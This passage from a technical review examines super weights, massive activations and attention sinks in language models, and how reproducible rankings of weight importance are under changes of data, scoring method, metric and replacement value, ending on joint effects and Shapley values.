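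| OLMo-7B | 4 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 525, 1113, 1693 |

When a model has several super weights, they usually connect different neurons to the same coordinate. Phi-3-mini is the exception, with two neurons that each write to the same three coordinates. Fine-tuning to follow instructions doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B have them in the same positions as their base models.

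### The massive activation

The spike in the down-projection matrix's output is a massive activation, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the spike stays at the same coordinate and almost the same size through most of the model. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight shrinks the spike by 75%.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the weight matters only because of this spike by deleting the weight and then restoring the massive activation by hand in the layer where it first appears. This raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the accuracy lost to the deletion, so the spike explains only part of the weight's importance.

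Measured by perplexity, the recovery was much weaker. On WikiText-2, perplexity fell from 1,211 to 721, which undoes only a tenth of the increase in loss. The 42% may also be too high, because the reported HellaSwag and Winogrande scores after the restoration equal the intact model's to two decimal places. That is hard to believe when perplexity is above 700, and it could be a copying error. On the other five benchmarks, the model regained 31% of the lost accuracy. The spike is therefore only part of the explanation. The super weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, and restoring the spike does not restore those smaller effects.

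Massive activations also make compression harder. Engineers often round activations to 8 bits, which spreads a limited number of steps over the whole range of values. One enormous value stretches that range, so the others are rounded more coarsely. Plain rounding of weights and activations raised the perplexity of Llama-7B from 5.68 to 5.83. When Yu and colleagues set the massive activation aside before rounding and put it back afterwards, perplexity was 5.74, close to the 5.71 of SmoothQuant, a method that rescales every coordinate.

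### What the spike does for the model

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced where the spike in Llama-2-7B comes from and what later layers do with it. They were looking for why attention heads give so much weight to the first token, and they arrived at neuron 7890 and coordinate 2533, which are connected by the super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model.

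The process begins with the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At later positions, an attention head averages vectors from several tokens, which evens out their differences. The first token can attend only to itself, so this averaging doesn't occur, and its vector varies much more from one text to another than the vectors at later positions.

Neuron 7890, in the second layer, responds strongly to this unusual vector. In Llama models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input $h$, passes one of them through a function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged, and multiplies the two. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in the neurons behind massive activations the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, $s$. The output at a spiking coordinate $k$ is then approximately

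$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that depends on the weights, including the super weight. Because of the square, an input that matches $s$ twice as well produces a spike four times as high. Most tokens barely match $s$ and produce no spike at all.

Before the next attention block, the model normalises each token's vector to a standard length. In the first token's vector, one coordinate is so large that normalising shrinks the others to almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that coordinate 2533 was then 263 times the average size. As a result, the first token's vector is practically the same whatever the token was.

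Many attention heads have learned to match this constant vector, so they direct much of their attention to the first token even when it is irrelevant to the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, the second-to-last layer adds a value of equal size and opposite sign, which cancels the spike before the model makes its prediction.

The identity of the first token hardly matters. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% produced a massive activation. Li and colleagues also created a sink in the middle of a text by preventing a token there from attending to any earlier token. Later tokens then directed their attention to it.

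A sink is useful because a head's attention must add up to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the values heads copy from the first token are close to zero. The massive activation therefore helps switch heads off, because a head that attends almost entirely to this token leaves the stream nearly unchanged.

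This may explain why deleting a super weight does so much harm. Without the spike, heads that would normally be off spread their attention over the actual text and add unwanted material to every token's vector in layer after layer.

### Whether models need spikes and sinks

Researchers disagree about how closely the spikes and the sinks depend on each other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute both to one mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, they removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token, which prevented the massive activation. The share of heads in the affected layers that used the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

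Sun, Canziani and colleagues think the two occur together only because of the usual design of transformers. They trained a series of models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the design or training each time.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
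| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| An adjustable gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models have sinks but only modest spikes. The last model has enormous spikes but few sinks, which also suggests that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby text. The gated model has very little of either, presumably because an explicit gate serves the same purpose. None of these changes raised perplexity.

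These findings are compatible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues altered a trained model whose heads already relied on the spike, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the conditions before training, so their models could learn to manage without it. Llama-7B as trained depends on its super weight, but language modelling doesn't require one. The erasure effect and Optimal Brain Surgeon's score differ in a similar way, because the erasure effect keeps the remaining weights fixed, while Optimal Brain Surgeon's score assumes they are adjusted to compensate.

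Researchers also disagree about whether this mechanism helps the model. Li and colleagues normalised the output of each attention head during training, which weakened the sinks and lowered the validation loss of a small model from 2.78 to 2.74. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that sinks are useful but too rigid, because the constant vector makes attention less responsive to the input. They weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some coordinates of the input to attention. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These gains are small, but they suggest that the trained model's sinks are stronger than necessary.

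### The linguistic-region interpretation

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) disabled LLaMA-2 by altering one weight a year before the super weight paper, but they interpreted the result very differently. Their paper, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, was inspired by brain research that associates language with particular areas of the brain. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on six languages and recorded which weights changed least, on the theory that weights encoding the general rules of language would change little. Disturbing the most stable 1% of weights in the 7B model raised its perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000, compared with 6.8 when they disturbed a random 1%. When they disturbed the most stable 3%, the model failed in all 30 languages they tested.

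In a follow-up, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) selected weights by the absolute value of weight times gradient, summed over training in the six languages. This is the WAG score without its sign. Deleting the top 3% of each matrix raised perplexity above 40,000 in each of the 11 languages in their main comparison. Deleting the bottom 3% had almost no effect, and deleting a random 3% raised perplexity slightly (from 6.8 to 7.9 in Arabic). They concluded that the selected weights form a core region of linguistic competence.

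The random control does not show whether the damage comes from the whole region or from a single critical weight within it, because a random 3% of the weights has only a 3% chance of including any given super weight. Zhang and colleagues state that their region includes the outlier dimensions, which are coordinates where a disturbance does exceptional damage. These are 1512 and 2533 in the 7B model, and 2100 and 4743 in the 13B model. The super weights of these two models write to coordinates 2533 and 4743, respectively.

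In one experiment on the 13B model, Zhao and colleagues changed the value of a single weight, other than the super weight, instead of deleting it. After normalising a vector, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Resetting the weight for coordinate 2100 in the second layer to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by 4 raised perplexity to 258, and multiplying it by 10 raised perplexity to 4,363. The same changes at two randomly chosen coordinates had no noticeable effect, and neither did changing the weight for coordinate 2100 one layer earlier.

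Larger increases to the weight did more damage. This suggests that training had made the weight very small to limit the signal in coordinate 2100, and that resetting it to 1 was the largest increase of the three. If so, the experiment shows that too much of this signal ruins the model, but it does not show whether the model needs the weight.

Zhang and colleagues recognised that the outlier dimensions alone might be causing the collapse, so they repeated some deletions but spared those dimensions. The table gives the 13B model's perplexity after they deleted the five highest-scoring dimensions from various sets of matrices. The intact model's perplexity is about 5.9.

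| Where the five dimensions were deleted | Outliers included | Outliers spared |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and down-projection matrices | 41,841 | 591 |
| Feed-forward matrices only | 32,573 | 8.1 |
| Attention only, by stream coordinate | 526 | 163 |
| Attention only, by position within the heads | 33.5 | 29.8 |

In the feed-forward matrices, where the super weight is, almost all of the damage comes from the outliers. The attention matrices contain other important weights. Deleting ten particular dimensions from the attention and down-projection matrices raised perplexity to 513,998 even when the outliers were spared, whereas deleting ten random dimensions raised it only to 7.0. So Zhang and colleagues are right that the outliers don't explain all of the damage.

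The claim that the model lost *linguistic* competence in particular is harder to accept, because perplexity on text in 30 languages will rise after any severe damage to a language model, whatever the damaged part does. For the super weight, the explanation based on attention sinks fits the evidence better. One number is far too little to hold the rules of 30 languages, but it can set the height of a spike that every later layer relies on. The spike is nearly the same for every text in every language, which explains why losing it affects all of them.

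A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence of regions that serve particular languages. They took the top 1% of weights for one language and left out any that also scored very high or very low for the other five, which should exclude most weights that every language needs. Deleting the weights this left for Russian raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, a closely related language. Perplexity rose only from 17.1 to 17.9 in Spanish and from 10.9 to 11.1 in Japanese.

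The result for Arabic exam questions is less convincing. Deleting the Arabic weights cut accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, but the test excluded every question whose correct answer was A. The same deletion raised the average probability of answering A from 0.36 to 0.64. Much of the drop could therefore come from a preference for the letter A, and even the intact model scored barely above chance.

### Which models have super weights

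Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They deleted super weights in five models, using coordinates from Yu and colleagues. In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights in the down-projection matrices.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy on ARC-Easy before and after (%) |
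|---|---|---|---|
| *Published coordinates* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.9 → 8.9 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
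| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.1 → 24.0 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

Oddly, OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Experimenters score such a test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answers, so a model can pick the right one even when it gives all four tiny probabilities and can no longer write a sentence.

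Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the second group that the phenomenon is not universal. This may be true, but their experiment cannot establish it, because they never searched those five models for activation spikes. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), so size is a poor guide to a weight's importance, as Yu and colleagues' control with 7,000 large weights had already shown. Llama-3.1-8B is also closely related to Llama-3-8B, which collapsed after three weights were deleted, so it would be surprising if Llama-3.1-8B had no super weights.

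Massive activations also occur in other Qwen and Gemma models, but a single weight isn't necessarily responsible for them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two early blocks build up the spike in Qwen2.5-7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene at more than one stage in Qwen2-7B to remove its effects entirely. In such models, one deletion might leave enough of the spike for the model to keep working. A search for spikes also has to use more than one prompt, since only 9 of the 58 positions that Subramanian and colleagues found in OLMo-1B appeared in all 1,000 of their text samples.

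### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues found that training only a model's most important weights did not teach it a new task. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights on ARC-Easy and froze the rest of the model. Accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Training the immediate neighbours of these weights in the matrix as well, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help.

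| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy on ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| 4,096 selected as super weights | 26.3 |
| 4,096 random, from the down-projection matrices | 64.2 |
| Low-rank update to the down-projection matrices | 68.8 |
| Low-rank update to the attention matrices | 66.9 |

The control with random weights shows that training a few thousand scattered weights can work, although it was run only once. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight can be important without being trainable on its own. They suggest that each change to such a weight disturbs large activations, which lead to large gradients and further large changes.

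Caution is needed because the paper is inconsistent about which weights it trained. The methods section describes a ranking by size, while the limitations section refers to Yu and colleagues' coordinates. There are only two such coordinates for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the selected weights must have been large weights outside that set.

The training steps may also have been too big for these weights. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate in every experiment, and a change in a weight has a larger effect on the output if the weight's input is large. In one of the runs that included neighbouring weights, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, which is typical of steps that are too big. A run with a much lower learning rate would show whether these weights are untrainable.

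The low-rank updates used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices to each chosen matrix, so that every weight in the chosen matrix can change a little. Subramanian and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention matrices and left the down-projection matrices unchanged. OLMo-1B improved at the task without any change to its super weights.

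## Reproducibility: whether a ranking survives a change in the test

A ranking is reproducible if researchers get a similar order when they repeat it on new data. Deleting a super weight does so much damage that the effect shows up on almost any test. Deleting most other weights has a tiny effect, so their ranking may depend more on the test than on the network.

### Split halves and the noise floor

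To measure reproducibility, researchers divide the data into two halves at random, make a ranking from each half and compare the two. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of weight $i$, then for $n$ weights

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If five weights rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one half of the data and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, the correlation is 0.8.

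A split-half correlation compares rankings that each use only half the data, so it understates the reproducibility of a ranking made from all the data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, corrects for this with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, which raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.75.

A correlation over all the weights barely reflects the few with the highest scores, which are often the ones of interest. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead takes the 100 highest-scoring connections from each half and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Random lists overlap by 0.5 to 6.8% on this measure, and the real ones overlapped at least several times as much.

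The noise floor is the smallest effect that a researcher can distinguish from rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even a meaningless change to a calculation moves the loss slightly. To find the floor, a researcher makes a sham change about the size of a rounding error and records how far the loss moves. Repeating the same run may not reveal rounding errors, because the computer may make the same ones.

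### Mishra's tests of reasoning models

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested several of the choices behind a ranking on four small models that reason in writing before they answer. Two are distilled, meaning they were trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The other two are Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. Each pair has one model with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion.

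Mishra measured the importance of each attention head by how much the loss on certain tokens rose when the head's average output replaced its actual output. Mishra then deleted the lowest-ranked heads by zeroing their weights and measured accuracy on more than 500 new problems from GSM8K. The number of heads deleted was enough to roughly halve accuracy when the ranking came from the reasoning tokens.

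A ranking of heads can depend on which tokens are scored. The final answer determines whether a response is correct, but these models usually state it at the end of their reasoning, so they only have to copy it. The loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which means the correct token had a probability above 99.6%. With the reasoning removed, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65. In the distilled models, scoring the answer tokens gave one head 97% or more of the total importance and left the rest in a nearly arbitrary order. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost when Mishra ranked heads by the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens.

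| Model | Heads deleted | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The harm is clear in the smaller models, where it appeared in all five repeats. Three repeats are too few to tell whether it also occurs in the larger ones. In the distilled 7B model, the three repeats gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, although they differed only in the sample of 128 solved problems used for scoring.

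Mishra also ranked the heads by the answer tokens with the reasoning removed, so there was nothing to copy. That ranking did just as badly, at 27.6 and 35.9 points below the reasoning-token ranking in the two smaller models, so copying the answer doesn't fully explain the poor results. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model has to write out its reasoning, and only a score on reasoning tokens measures whether it still can.

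Before the experiment, Mishra predicted that pruning by answer tokens would do more harm in models where one head held more of the importance. The rank correlation across the four models was −0.80, the opposite of what Mishra predicted. However, random orderings of four items give a correlation this low or lower one time in six, and two of the four measurements of harm are very uncertain. The larger model in each pair also has more concentrated importance, so size could explain the result. Mishra calls the question unresolved.

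Each distilled model had the same dominant head in every repeat, so the top of a ranking can be stable when the rest is not. Deleting that head alone lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because deleting one of only three random heads tested in the 7B model also lowered accuracy by 45 points.

The distilled 1.5B model has 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Deleting a single neuron changed the reasoning-token loss by a median of 0.000024, below the noise floor of 0.0001. Mishra therefore deleted neurons in larger groups and measured how well the rankings of those groups agreed between halves of the data.

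| Neurons per group | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| More than 100 | above 0.8 |

The negative value for groups of three is presumably noise, since there is no reason for the two halves to produce opposite rankings. Rankings became repeatable for groups of about 100 neurons, the same size at which the effects rose above the noise floor.

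Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between large and small parts. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each example of a task, then looked for parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. The recurring parts made up a median of 88.6% of an example's selection for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% for single neurons. Different examples may use different neurons, so the low figure is not necessarily noise, but a ranking of neurons from a few examples may not apply to others.

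Mishra also deleted neurons in groups of 100 and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of the effects of deleting its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean a lower loss, but deleting the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

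Single effects often fail to add up because weights can back up or counteract one another, but this is weak evidence of it. The single effects are below the noise floor, and adding 100 of them also adds up any errors that share a sign. The paper describes the neuron effects as deletions in one place and as gradient estimates in another, and both can have such errors. Every measured deletion subtracts the same loss for the intact network, so an error in that loss enters the sum 100 times. A gradient estimate leaves out the curvature term, which is usually positive near a minimum. Mishra's gradient estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true deletions, too low to pass the paper's own check.

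Mishra tried to isolate each head's importance for reasoning by subtracting its importance for matched text without reasoning. The new ranking differed from the original about as much as it differed between halves of the data (1.00, 1.08 and 0.97 times as much for the top 5, 10 and 20% of heads). With this much noise, the method can't distinguish importance specific to reasoning from general importance.

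Deleting the top 1% of neurons by the reasoning-specific score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42. Deleting the top 1% by the original score raised it by 0.70, and deleting random groups raised it by at most 0.085. An engineer who wants to preserve reasoning should therefore protect the neurons with the highest original scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the neurons with the highest reasoning-specific scores are specific to reasoning, which depends on how much deleting them harms other text.

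All of these results come from one kind of task, and the neuron results come from one family of models. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the distilled models' reasoning, which could explain why the distilled 7B model was 20 points less accurate than the ordinary one even when intact.

### The calibration text

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked feed-forward neurons by their activations, without deleting any. Rankings from two samples of the same text source had a median correlation of 0.98. When they switched from Wikipedia articles to the Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper text, the correlation fell to 0.62. Sampling noise can't explain the fall, because two equally noisy rankings of the same thing would still correlate at 0.98. The neurons' importance therefore differs between the two kinds of text, and a split-half test within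 one source would not detect this difference.

The search for super weights has a similar problem. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for them in mixture-of-experts models, where each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks and only a few of them process each token. The original method uses a single prompt because it assumes that a super weight produces a spike whatever the input. But some of the spikes Wesel found with the prompt "Apple Inc. is a worldwide tech company" disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. An average could also hide a weight that matters only for rare inputs, so deleting the candidate weights gives better evidence. When Wesel did this, only one of the models, Qwen3-MoE, stopped writing coherent text.

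The same uncertainty applies to whole layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares several methods of searching for layers that a model can do without. It finds that the calibration text and objective affect which layers look redundant more than the search method does.

### The scoring method

Two methods can rank components differently even on the same data. Li and Subramani scored the same examples with two gradient-based estimates of what happens when a component's activation changes, and the scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods selected sets of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, selected sets with an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the selection more than the choice of task did.

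Reproducibility doesn't show which ranking is right. Ranking weights by magnitude uses no data, so it gives exactly the same result every time, yet it is a poor guide to what a model needs. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in scores that do use data. They ranked the rows of all the weight matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where a row holds the weights that produce one output number. They compared the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, then zeroed the 30% of rows that ranked lowest with 128 samples.

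| Score | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average size of the output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps between a neutral input and the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation divides credit for the output among the parts of each layer in turn. These two scores were the least stable, but removing rows by them did far less damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wanda, which ranks weights within a layer, whereas Eswar and colleagues pooled rows from every layer. The 8 samples were also among the 128, which inflates all the correlations slightly. Even so, Wanda's rankings had a correlation of 0.9998, and it still discarded rows that the model needed.

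### The metric

Perplexity and accuracy can rank the same deletions differently because accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores highest. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that the correlation between the two measures under compression ranges from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for questions requiring numerical answers.

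Mishra also recommends accuracy over perplexity, but on weaker evidence. According to the paper's abstract, perplexity barely changed when accuracy collapsed, but in the distilled 1.5B model, erasing weights by the answer-token ranking raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by 24. The two measures gave opposite results only in the ordinary 7B model, where the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

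Accuracy depends on the form of the question. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) pruned a model and retested it on questions it had answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of options. The pruned model often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from the list. Wesel saw an extreme case in Qwen3-MoE. Without its super weights, the model scored above chance on MMLU but answered a question about a restaurant with "Oh Oh" and rows of asterisks. Wesel generated that text with a setting that makes word choice unusually random. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

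Averaging over tasks can also hide differences. When Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda using four calibration texts, the model kept between 34.0% and 34.9% of its overall performance each time. The four versions differed by 7.2 points on general text and 7.1 on programming, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

### The replacement value

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* showed that replacing weights with zero is nearly equivalent to replacing them with their average. The positive and negative weights in a matrix almost cancel out, so their average is close to zero.

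Many researchers delete an activation instead of a weight, and the average of an activation can be far from zero. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 9 for half of the tokens and 11 for the rest, and that the next layer has learned to subtract 10. If a constant $a$ replaces the activation $x$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-a)^2 = \text{Var}(x) + (\bar{x}-a)^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, gives an error of 1. Replacing it with zero gives an error of 101. Only 1 of the 101 comes from losing what the neuron conveys about the token, and the other 100 comes from removing a constant that the next layer expects.

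Zeroing a weight has the same side effect. The weight contributes $wx$ to a sum, and setting $w$ to zero removes the average contribution $w\bar{x}$ along with the part that varies. The close agreement between replacing weights with zero and replacing them with the average weight therefore doesn't show that the erasure effect measures only lost information. A researcher could separate the lost information from the lost average by deleting the weight and adding its average contribution back. Mishra scored heads by substituting their average output but pruned them by zeroing their weights, so the scores leave out any harm from losing that average.

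Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can harm a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, it can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. If it receives the component's value for the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of one, and its loss is infinite.

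To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation $A(x)$ with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;\, A \leftarrow a)$ is the prediction with $a$ in place of the activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The search for the best constant $a$ starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of which beats the best one. The average is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error, but language models are far from linear.

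Li and Janson tested this on the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For reference, they measured the effect of replacing each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information but disturbs little else.

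| Replacement for the activation | Mean effect | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random other sentence | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Value from the same sentence with other names (reference) | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, replacing it with the optimal constant had 11% of the effect of replacing it with zero and 33% of the effect of replacing it with the average. The replacement value also changes how the components rank.

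However, the optimal constant does not suit every purpose because, like Optimal Brain Surgeon, it measures how well a slightly adjusted model could do without the component. A component that supplies a vital constant has no effect by this measure, although the existing model would fail without it.

The replacement value also matters less in some experiments. Li and Subramani repeated their deletions with averages instead of zeros, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. They deleted whole sets of components, chosen in advance by other scores, and counted wrong answers. A ranking of single components by small shifts in probability is more sensitive to the replacement value.

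### What a report of a ranking must state

Another team can repeat a ranking only if the report specifies:

- the exact model and the numerical precision of the calculation
- the parts deleted (weights, rows, neurons or heads), how many at a time, and whether the ranking compares parts within a layer or across the whole model
- whether the scores come from actual deletions or from an estimate, and how well the estimate matches a sample of deletions
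- the source, number and length of the calibration texts
- the tokens that count towards the loss
- the replacement value and, if it is an average, the data and token positions behind it
- the test used to measure the damage, including the form of the questions and the settings for generating text
- the noise floor, the split-half agreement for parts of the size ranked, and the spread of results over fresh calibration samples.

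Small errors in such a description matter. Mishra's definition of the reasoning-token score refers to "final-answer tokens", evidently by mistake. A team that followed the definition literally would use the tokens that the paper warns against.

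## Joint effects: weights that back up, cancel or need one another

However reproducible it is, a ranking of single deletions only describes networks that are missing one weight. Compression removes millions of weights at once, and a claim about a region of a model concerns all the region's weights together. Both depend on the joint effect of a set of weights $S$, which is the loss with the whole set at zero, minus the loss of the intact network:

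$$\Delta_S = L(w \text{ with } w_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S) - L(w)$$

If the weights acted independently, the joint effect would equal the sum of their single effects. The interaction of two weights measures how far it departs from that sum:

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

### Backup, joint requirement and cancellation

Suppose a neuron receives the same signal through two weights, each of which adds 1 to its sum. The neuron switches on if the sum reaches a threshold, and the loss is 0 if it is on and 1 if it is off. With a threshold of 1, the weights back each other up, so deleting either one leaves the loss at 0, while deleting both raises it to 1. With a threshold of 2, the neuron needs both weights, so deleting either one raises the loss to 1, and deleting the other as well does not raise it further.

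Two weights can also cancel. In the two-weight example from the section on saliency, the minimum is at $w^* = (1, -0.8)$, and the Hessian has 2 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it. Deleting both weights costs

$$\Delta_{12} = \tfrac12 h_{11}w_1^2 + \tfrac12 h_{22}w_2^2 + h_{12}w_1w_2 = 1.00 + 0.64 - 1.44 = 0.20$$

The interaction is the mixed term, which Optimal Brain Damage leaves out. If the second weight were +0.8 instead, deleting each weight alone would raise the loss by as much as before, but the mixed term would be +1.44 and deleting both would raise the loss by 3.08.

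| Case | First deleted | Second deleted | Both deleted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both required | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cancellation, $w^* = (1, -0.8)$ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.20 | −1.44 |
| Opposite sign, $w^* = (1, 0.8)$ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 3.08 | +1.44 |

The last two networks have identical single effects, but their joint effects differ by a factor of 15. The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the cause, because it is negative both for weights that need each other and for weights that cancel.

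Testing every pair is still not enough. If any one of three weights can do the job, all the single and pairwise effects are zero, and only deleting all three does any harm. In general, the joint effect is a sum over every non-empty subset $T$ of the deleted set:

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I_T$$

For a single weight, $I_T$ is the effect of erasing that weight. For a larger subset $T$, $I_T$ is the part of the joint effect that the smaller subsets inside $T$ do not account for. A set of 26 components has about 67 million of these terms.

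### The Shapley value

The Shapley value condenses all the joint effects into one number per weight. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. To calculate it, delete all the weights one after another and record how much each deletion adds to the loss. Then repeat this for every possible order and average the results:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[\Delta_{P_i(R)\,\cup\,\{i\}} - \Delta_{P_i(R)}\right]$$

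Here $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $P_i(R)$ is the set of weights deleted before weight $i$. Two weights have only two orders, so

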